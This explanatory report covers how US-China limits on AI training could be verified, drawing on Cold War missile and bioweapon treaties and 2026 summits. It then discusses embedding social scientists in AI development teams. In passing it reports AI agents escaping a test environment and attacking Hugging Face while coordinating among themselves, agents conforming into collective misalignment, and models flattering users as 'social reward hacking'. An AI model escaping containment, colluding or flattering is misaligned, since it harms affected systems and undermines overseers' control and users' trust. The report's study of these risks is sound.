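The largest training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many American developers used from 2023, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^27 calculations lasting 100 days would need about 290,000 such chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a few hundred thousand American homes. Satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines needed. A developer could do the same work with fewer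 chips by using newer ones, and a cheat could spread a run over several sites, but the total equipment and power use would still be conspicuous.

A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations would need only about 2,900 of those chips and 4 megawatts of power, so it could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors could therefore enforce a treaty limit on frontier runs much more easily than a limit on every run above the EU's threshold. They will also have to look for smaller runs as training methods improve.

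Inspectors could count chips too. Suppose a government declares where all its chips are and secretly moves 1 per cent of them. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. But random checks cannot reveal chips that nobody declared. To find those, inspectors would have to count chips at the factories, and China would have to let them into the plants that make chips for Huawei.

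Finding a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training, and inspectors could check whether those records accounted for the snapshots. The system would need chips that the owner cannot tamper with and that the inspecting country cannot use for spying.

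Once a developer releases a model, a rival government can test what it does, as the American and British governments did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Before release, outside testers depend on the developer to show them its best model rather than a weaker one.

Some AI work would probably escape any inspector. A researcher can carry a better training method in their head. A finished model is a file that somebody can copy, and distilling it into a smaller model takes little computing. A country could also obey a limit on training while using its existing models to speed up secret research.

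### The missile limits that held

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each country defend two sites against incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and set separate limits for submarines.

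Both governments had reasons to prefer limits to an arms race. If one built a large missile defence, the other could overwhelm it by building more missiles, probably for less than the defence cost. Both would then have spent heavily without becoming safer. The Soviet Union had also caught up in the number of missiles, so a freeze did not leave it permanently behind.

Neither side had to admit inspectors, because missile silos and large radars take years to build and satellites can photograph them. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide such sites from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints.

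The Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border areas where the treaty allowed early-warning radars. American satellites found it in 1983. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived because the United States could see the violation and had time to react before the Soviet Union could build a working national missile defence. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

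The freeze limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States had already begun putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union followed, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Governments could repeat that mistake with AI if they cap the size of training runs and developers find other ways to make models more capable.

### The biological weapons ban that failed

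The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature six weeks before the Moscow agreements. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military had little use for them. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

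Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. It became the cover for a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not inspect the site, and the Russian government did not admit it until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. The most useful evidence about the wider programme came from scientists who defected.

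Without inspections, countries that kept their word also got no credit for it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States also had a secret programme until he toured American sites in 1991. Governments then spent years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. AI companies would have the same objection to foreign inspectors in their laboratories.

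### Which case AI resembles

An agreement limited to the biggest AI training runs would have a better chance of success than one banning dangerous research, because large data centres are easier to detect than the work done inside them. A 400-megawatt site is as hard to hide as a missile field. But the same site can design medicines or train a model to break into computers, and only the software differs, just as the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon.

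In other respects, AI is harder to limit than missiles or germ weapons. Armies owned the missiles, but most frontier models belong to private companies that depend on them for income. The US government thought germ weapons were nearly worthless, and no government thinks that about AI. Definitions are also harder to keep current. A missile silo built in 1972 still fit the definition of a silo ten years later, but if negotiators spend three years defining a dangerous training run, their definition may be out of date by the time they finish.

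Commercial AI development is also easier for rivals to observe than Biopreparat was. Developers sell their best models to the public, hire from one another and publish results, so a rival would probably notice if a leading company stopped releasing new models. A secret state AI programme would provide fewer clues.

### The September summit in Washington

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said that he and China both wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

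The visit nevertheless produced two promises. The White House announced them in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government confirmed them the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next session in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text refers to AI, but the American text uses "super intelligence," a term the White House said both sides had agreed to use.

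According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces but made no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

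A channel for communicating about incidents could still prevent a disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's letters, and the two governments set up a hotline the following year. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick message could have explained that it was an accident.

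But OpenAI was slow to connect the real attack to its test, and a government cannot warn a rival about something its own companies have not noticed or reported. A hotline therefore works better when domestic law strictly requires companies to report incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the hotline.

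*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by a Russian state outlet, reported that by 11 November Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun. The hotline was not ready, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent gave no starting date and no details of how alerts would work. He also said the two governments planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful even without trust, since a good test for dangerous abilities works on anyone's model. But a rival might also use a detailed test for hacking skills to learn what to train for.

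### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

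Headlines then reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC, in which he reportedly added that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, as EconoTimes describes it, says Trump called for cooperation but mentions no specific safety mechanism. September's announcements on AI promised a dialogue and a channel, not guardrails. The phrase is best read as Trump's description of a conversation, with no agreed terms that anyone could follow or violate.

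Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." The first standard would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large operation. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

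In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending that to other major military decisions would be an advance if both sides meant it, and they would give up little, since few commanders want a machine to start a war. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't. Requiring only that a person be "involved" would also be a weak limit. An officer could approve 1,000 targets in under three hours, spending ten seconds on each, and still be involved in every strike.

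Bessent saw no conflict between this understanding and the race. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Wider agreements

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

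Britain has proposed something broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). The G20 is a better forum than a group of allies because it includes both the United States and China. It also gives Trump a place in the talks, though he had rejected global rules 11 days before Burnham spoke.

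| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI | Under way | Nobody by law; both governments have promised to talk |
| US-China incident channel | In development | Nobody by law; no published list of incidents to report |
| People involved in military AI decisions | Described by Bessent; no agreed text published | Nobody by law |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Two years of drafting ahead | Nobody yet; legal force undecided |
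| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Nobody |

### Whether a stronger agreement is possible

Optimists point out that an AI system that escaped human control, or a terrorist who used AI to make a weapon, could devastate both China and the United States. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on "working-level engagement" and crisis management in September suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy. In the Cold War, too, a hotline came before any limit on missiles, but the limit took another nine years, and in September Dario Amodei was worried about what might happen within 6 to 12 months.

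Others think a serious limit is out of reach while both governments see AI as a way to win. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that "both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," but that the competitive value they see in AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." The best historical support for this view is Biopreparat, the Soviet program that developed biological weapons after Moscow had signed a ban on them. That history is a powerful argument against a pledge nobody can check, but a much weaker one against a cap on enormous training runs, which each country could partly monitor by satellite. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) allows for both possibilities, since the rest of its title advises against counting them out.

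A third group suspects that China wants agreements because they would weaken its competitors. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that writes international standards gives its own companies an edge. China proposed a global AI initiative or action plan every year from 2023 to 2025 and has courted developing countries with talk of inclusiveness. If those countries adopt Chinese-style rules, Chinese companies can sell to them easily, while American companies face extra costs and political dilemmas. The rules also reflect the Communist Party's priorities. For example, a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics," including territorial claims. Wong and Fedasiuk still want the United States to join the negotiations, because otherwise China would write the rules.

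They are mainly concerned with standards and markets, which doesn't show that a limit on dangerous training runs would favour China. In September, each side claimed that the same proposal would help the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state media thought Amodei's warnings were meant to preserve the American lead. Both suspicions have some basis, because the effect depends on the kind of limit. If the United States were six months ahead and both countries agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, China would catch up six months after the United States stopped. A common limit on the speed of development would instead keep China behind.

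Washington would prefer the speed limit and Beijing the ceiling. A workable deal might combine a speed limit with easier access to chips for civilian uses, or a ceiling with enough warning for the leader to prepare. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze only after it had caught up in missiles. Negotiators in 2026 have to find terms for two countries that are close but not level. The year's three meetings are not known to have produced a proposal for either kind of limit.

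## What would social scientists do in an AI development team?

Social scientists in an AI development team would study the people a system affects while its developers can still change it. They could help choose the problem, recruit the people who rate the model's answers, find out whose values its rules reflect, test the system with real users and track its effects after release. They would help do the company's work, unlike embedded evaluators, who check it on behalf of outsiders. A company can hire social scientists without waiting for a law to require it or a rival to do the same, so the proposal appeals to people who expect a race to weaken laws and pledges.

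### The argument for including them

Laws on AI usually come after the technology, and the people who write them work outside the companies that develop it. Developers make many early choices that look purely technical but can later harm people. Researchers trained to study behaviour and institutions can recognise these choices, which is the argument for having them present when developers make those decisions.

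Timing matters most for products that are hard to change once they are in use. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, point out that ethics committees often first assess a medical AI system when it reaches clinical trials, after developers have finished much of it. A chatbot is easier to correct because its developer replaces the model every few months and can fix problems that critics found in the previous version, although millions of people may have used that version by then.

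There is good evidence that harmful choices can look technical. McLennan and colleagues mention an algorithm, used on millions of patients, that turned out to be racially biased. Hospitals used it to find patients who needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because the American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as less needy. Choosing what to predict looks like a programmer's job, but here it affected who got care. Other dangerous mistakes really are technical. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 because it wasn't properly isolated, and a network engineer would be more likely than an anthropologist to notice that.

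The claim that social scientists would spot the harmful choices is harder to support. In its favour, one of the researchers who exposed the biased algorithm was an economist, Sendhil Mullainathan. But the researchers worked from outside, on a system that hospitals were already using. Social scientists' training also varies widely. An economist might ask what medical costs measure, while an expert on voting might not. Patients can also know things about a product that no researcher does, and then the researcher's skill lies in finding the right patients and asking them good questions.

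Developers could also learn to spot these problems themselves. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* notes that "embedded ethics" often means adding ethics lessons to engineering courses. McLennan and colleagues welcome this teaching but doubt that it can make every developer an expert in both fields.

Even if social scientists have the right skills, they might use them better at a university. A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), warned that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. The manager's organisation instead funds student fellowships at universities, which offer ethical oversight and more neutrality. But university researchers rarely see a model before its release. A company could employ some social scientists and give others outside the company access to its models,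 so that they can check what the employees find.

### How little AI safety research studies people

Published research suggests this kind of knowledge is scarce. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025. Almost 94 per cent relied on automated measurements, while about 1 per cent studied people. Even fewer drew on systems already in use. Companies may do more of this work internally without publishing it.

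Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that those in every discipline valued research on people more than they practised it. They recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference, so researchers in the wider field may be less enthusiastic. Technical researchers favoured such methods less than social researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines.

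Respondents named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Money should not stop a leading developer, since Anthropic was taking in $300,000 about every two and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Time is the greater problem in a race, because a company can run an automated test overnight but can't speed up a study of how people change over six months.

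### From choosing the problem to rating the answers

Suppose a company is building a chatbot to answer questions about health. Its managers might measure success by how many users get an answer without contacting a doctor. That measure is easy to collect, but it rewards the chatbot for reassuring people who are seriously ill. A social scientist could spend time in clinics, find out why people delay seeking help, and propose measuring whether they get the right care. The Rockefeller Foundation similarly argues that an algorithm for medical diagnosis should ultimately be judged by whether patients get better, not by its accuracy.

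The company then hires people to rate the chatbot's answers and trains the model to produce more of the answers they approve of. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) notes that raters' opinions and backgrounds can influence a system this way. The choice of raters therefore affects how the model behaves.

Suppose someone with diabetes asks a chatbot whether it is safe to skip lunch, and it says yes. The company shows the answer to 100 raters. Seventy know little about diabetes, and 14 of them (20 per cent) flag the answer as harmful. The other 30 take insulin or care for someone who does, and 24 of them (80 per cent) flag it because they know that missing a meal after a normal dose can make blood sugar fall dangerously low. Only 38 of the 100 raters flag the answer, so the company labels it safe by majority vote, and its records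 no longer show that most of the raters with relevant experience disagreed.

Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not help. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If 11 independent raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, but if they are each right only 40 per cent of the time, this falls to about 25 per cent. In the diabetes example only 38 per cent of raters see the danger, so a bigger panel would make the wrong verdict more likely. But if the company showed the answer to only three raters picked at random from the 100, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of them knew much about insulin.

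A social scientist would report the two groups separately and interview people from both to find out why they disagreed. Here the smaller group knows a relevant fact, so the company should follow its judgement. If the raters had split over a joke about religion, no fact would settle it. The company could block any answer that most members of some group find harmful, but that would give every group a veto, and the chatbot might end up refusing to discuss much. Researchers also have to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. If they compare 20 pairs of groups that agree, using the usual statistical threshold of 5 per cent, they should expect about one pair to appear to disagree.

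### Writing down the model's values

Developers also write documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and somebody has to decide whose values go into them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analysed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that researchers had paid too little attention to that question. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) adds that developers of safety methods often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether standards made for one population suit another.

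A social scientist can find out what a wider range of people want. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that their views broadly agreed with its Model Spec. Such a survey can still misjudge what minorities want. A random sample of 1,000 measures the whole population's view to within about 3 percentage points, but a minority that makes up 3 per cent of the sample has only 30 people in it, so the estimate of their view could be off by 18 points.

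Question wording matters too. Irving and Askell suggest that people may answer more accurately if they see an argument about two options before choosing between them. A survey designer could test whether the argument helps people think or just pushes them towards one answer.

What users like may also differ from what is good for them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, describes alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. An assistant trained only to please its user might resort to flattery, which Gabriel calls "social reward hacking." Psychologists could measure whether people who rate a flattering answer highly still approve of it a week later, after acting on it.

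### Testing with users and watching what happens

A test of the model alone can make the chatbot look much safer than it is in use. Suppose it gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time when users describe their symptoms fully, but only half the time when they leave something out. If 60 per cent of users give a full description, the advice is right 77 per cent of the time. If one in five of the people who get good advice then misunderstand or ignore it, only about 62 per cent of users follow good advice. These numbers are invented, but an experiment with real patients could measure the actual rates and show the company whether to improve the model's medical knowledge, the questions it asks or the way it explains its answers.

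Some of this testing can be quick. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* rejects the objection that user research slows frontier teams down. It recommends trying an idea on a few users in an afternoon and asking others to keep diaries while development continues. These methods could reveal that patients misread a warning, but not whether a year of using the chatbot makes nurses worse at recognising an emergency without it.

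Even a much larger test can miss rare harms. If the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases. At the same rate, it would seriously harm 10,000 of 100 million users. After release, a social scientist could look for those cases in hospital records, complaints and repeated surveys, and compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot. The company would need a way to pass the findings to the team training the next model, or it could repeat the mistake.

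Researchers may also need to study groups of AI agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that groups of agents can become misaligned by conforming to one another, and calls for help from sociology and psychology. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned agents can still do harm together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been sharing information on a message board, which no test of a single agent would have revealed. A sociologist who studies how rule-breaking spreads in organisations might have good ideas about what to look for, though nobody yet knows how well findings about people apply to AI agents.

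### Four proposals with different aims

Irving and Askell wanted better data about human judgement, and OpenAI, where they wrote their paper, was hiring social scientists to carry out the research. Their main example is a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which system was more truthful and useful. A person might be able to judge an argument they could never have thought of, just as a juror can follow an expert witness. But if the judge is biased, training could teach the systems to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to work well with judges above some level of ability and badly with those below it.

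"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed testing how good people are at judging debates by replacing the AI debaters with people, because AI could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language. In one prototype, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge who couldn't see it. One of the two had to lie. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture.

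In an informal debate about computer science, even the judge who was present believed the liar, because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater didn't notice. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. These trials were too small to prove much, but they suggest that the rules of a debate can matter as much as the judge's intelligence.

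AI models can now debate fluently, so researchers no longer need people to stand in for them. Most of the paper's questions about the judges still matter, such as whether training improves them, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether teams do better than individuals. Irving and Askell's main worry was that a method that doesn't work would do well in an experiment. This could happen because people are often poor liars, so an honest person may beat a human opponent and still lose to a well-trained AI.

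Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss, whose article is summarised in Experientia's *AI's social sciences deficit*, want AI engineers to draw on the full range of social science, including qualitative work, and object to relying only on quantitative methods such as laboratory experiments. In the diabetes example, an experiment could measure how often patients follow bad advice, while long interviews might reveal that some skip meals because they can't afford food.

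Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose widening AI safety evaluation to cover three levels: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. Their approach is sociotechnical, which means it treats a system's effects as the product of both the technology and the people and institutions using it. They borrow from safety engineering, where engineers once checked each part of a machine separately and later began studying how the parts and their operators work together.

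False information, for example, can be studied at three levels. A capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. An interaction study tests whether people believe the errors, which may depend on whether the product labels its output as AI-generated. At the level of society, researchers can study whether people are losing trust in the news. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most covered capability. Coverage of some categories was also narrower than the number of evaluations suggested. Of 83 evaluations of stereotypes and other representational harms, 60 covered only text, and 14 dealt with gender and occupation bias, six of them exclusively.

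McLennan and colleagues, who put moral reasoning first, propose that an ethicist join a medical AI team at the planning stage and work with it through programming, testing and use. The ethicist could have trained in sociology or anthropology, but must understand the technology and the relevant field of medicine. Their model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has attended laboratory meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-written papers at Harvard's Wyss Institute.

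An embedded ethicist would explain which moral theory supports a recommendation and why it suits the project, and would ideally publish unresolved disagreements as far as confidentiality allows. The lead developer could still make the final decision. McLennan and colleagues would not give the ethicist power to govern the project, because they think it would discourage open discussion. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept, but the company could still release a product after the ethicist had argued well against it.

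Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, developed socio-technical integration research (STIR) to make scientists more aware of their own choices. He spent nearly three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, then set up a wider project that placed social scientists and humanities scholars in more than 30 laboratories, usually for 12 weeks. Each core investigator worked in two similar laboratories in different countries or regions for comparison.

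The visitor repeatedly asks laboratory members what they are working on, why they chose one method over another, what else they could do and who might be affected. Fisher calls this "midstream modulation," because it happens after officials fund the research and before anyone regulates or sells the result. Social considerations influence the work unnoticed at first, and the questions are meant to make scientists notice them and then take them into account deliberately. A summary of the project's outcomes on Grantome recommends regular, structured conversations that do not tell scientists what to do. Some hosts were suspicious at first and called the visitors "spies" or "the psychoanalyst."

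STIR studied mostly university laboratories and some private ones. A frontier AI company might let a visitor ask questions for 12 weeks, but it could release a new model in that time. A permanent member of staff would have longer to win colleagues' trust, but also more reason to avoid annoying them.

None of the four proposals gives the public a direct say in what a company builds. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning AI with one person's values, because they consider even that difficult. OpenAI's survey comes closer, but the company chose the questions and decides what to do with the answers.

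| Proposal | What the researcher does | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and Askell | Runs experiments on people who judge AI | Better data on human judgement |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Studies users and society as well as the model | Wider safety evaluation |
| McLennan and colleagues | Works through moral problems with developers | Moral reflection |
| Fisher's STIR | Asks scientists about their everyday choices | Scientists' awareness of social effects |
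| Public surveys like OpenAI's | Asks people how a model should behave | Democratic voice |

These aims can conflict. In the diabetes example, better data would reveal the disagreement among raters, while a simple public vote would hide it again. In the religious joke example, no amount of data could settle whose view should win, and an ethicist has no more right to decide for everyone than an engineer does. A development team would need several of these approaches, and someone with the authority to choose between them when they conflict.

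### What developers' social research groups do now

Anthropic has brought much of its social research together in the Anthropic Institute, which co-founder Jack Clark leads. The company describes the institute's staff as engineers, economists and social scientists. It formed the institute from three teams: one that tests the limits of its models, one that studies how people use AI, and one that tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

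The institute's May 2026 research agenda (Anthropic, 2026) includes questions about how beliefs and writing styles change when many people consult the same few models, whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking, and how much a model's written constitution affects its behaviour in use. According to the agenda, the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes," such as what data to publish and how to release new technology.

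OpenAI's social science work is mostly economic. Its *Research and analysis* page has reports on how people use ChatGPT, how businesses adopt AI and how it affects productivity. Its economists in residence are academics who join the team part-time. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched an exchange to support outside researchers studying AI's economic effects. Earlier, in February, Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company had disbanded the team, whose job was to keep AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. It moved the members to other roles and made the team's former leader "chief futurist."

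Google DeepMind has advertised for a social science researcher to study the political, economic, social and cultural effects of artificial general intelligence. Another advertisement was for a senior psychologist or sociologist who could turn psychological knowledge into technical safety protocols for models. It emphasized developmental psychology, which suggests the work concerns children and teenagers.

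Most of the work these companies describe happens after release, and much of it is economics. That work is useful to governments, but it leaves out many of the early choices that the argument for including social scientists depends on. The psychologist DeepMind wanted and Zoë Hitzig would both work closer to development. Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI before joining the Anthropic Institute to connect its economic research to the training of models.

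## Does having social scientists in the team change what gets built?

Social scientists and ethicists who join technical teams change how some of their colleagues think. There is less evidence that they change the design of a product, and very little that they stop or delay a release. In the health chatbot example, an engineer who starts to wonder why patients skip meals is thinking differently. The design changes if the company rewrites the chatbot's questions as a result, and the release decision changes if the company holds the chatbot back until patients can use it safely.

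### Laboratories that took in an outsider

Erik Fisher's first study, in the Colorado engineering laboratory, found some change in both researchers' awareness and their decisions. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a web page summarising the work by Fisher and Roop Mahajan, researchers came to see that social influences affected their choices and that they could adjust those choices. Fisher did not try to change any decision, but one researcher altered several.

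*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) uses Fisher's method and distinguishes awareness from behaviour. The study followed early-career scientists in a large German research project on COVID-19. A public health researcher talked with each scientist weekly for 12 weeks about upcoming decisions. Five scientists joined, and one dropped out for lack of time. The researcher asked the other four the same questions before and after the 12 weeks.

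One scientist at first named only project partners and companies as having a stake in the work, but by the end included anyone who uses public spaces. Another had thought that talking to the public took time away from the laboratory, but after 12 weeks found it encouraging and planned to take part in an open day. Behaviour changed less. One scientist looked for ways to make a product cheaper, the study's closest example of a changed design, and another divided project money differently.

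With only four people and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the conversations caused these changes. If each scientist had a one-in-five chance of changing something about a project within 12 weeks anyway, the chance that at least one of the four would do so is 59 per cent (1 − 0.8^4). The scientists may also have learned which answers the interviewer hoped to hear, and Fisher, who developed the method, helped write the paper. In *Research integrity in practice* (2026), a study of a different kind of training, participants often said that discussing ethical dilemmas had made them more aware, but only one described a specific change to their research, which was to do fewer interviews.

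Ethicists have been more directly involved in design at the Technical University of Munich, where researchers have run seven embedded projects in medical AI since 2019. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ethicists and social scientists attend team meetings, interview developers and patients, and look for bias. In one project, an ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers built an algorithm to advise hospitals on moral dilemmas. The team chose the moral framework and worked out which facts about a patient the algorithm should consider, so the ethicist helped shape the design. But the people who ran the projects wrote this account, and nobody has compared their systems with similar ones built without an ethicist.

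A social scientist's standing in the team probably matters too. Balmer and Bulpin (2013), in *Left to their own devices*, describe joining a student team in a competition to engineer living organisms. The team treated Balmer, a social scientist, as an equal of its science and engineering advisers, which made the students more willing to put time into the social side of the project. Engineers may give less time to a social scientist they see as a visitor.

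These studies say little about release, because most of the teams were doing research and had no product to launch.

### The genome project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, launched in 1990 to map human DNA, included the largest early attempt to study a technology's social effects while scientists were still developing it. James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health, set aside 3 per cent of the budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications, and the share later rose to 5 per cent. Training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, and 5 per cent of that would be $1.25 billion.

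The programme funded a great deal of research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination, and helped lay the groundwork for a 2008 American law that bans health insurers and employers from discriminating based on people's genes. Critics complained that it had no reliable way to influence policy and did not steer the science. Most of the money went to university researchers, who published findings that the scientists mapping the genome did not have to act on.

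The genome project also faced a race. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would finish first, and the public project brought its own deadline forward. The project's leaders and funders made that decision, and the ethics programme had no power to delay it.

Critics can fairly say that spending 5 per cent of a budget on the programme did not give it influence over the science, but it was a poor test of embedding because it mostly paid people to study the project from outside. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) mentions a closer arrangement at the Center for Neurotechnology, an American research centre that included an ethics team in its work for ten years.

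### What ethics staff in companies say

Unlike laboratories, companies have launch dates, sales targets and competitors. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. Their training ranged from computer science to the humanities and social sciences. Most said that product teams were friendly and claimed to want their help, so a lack of awareness was not the main problem.

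Changing a product was harder, for three reasons. Managers set launch dates, and ethics staff had no authority to demand changes that would delay a launch. Companies rewarded employees for growth in revenue or users, while the benefit of preventing harm was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

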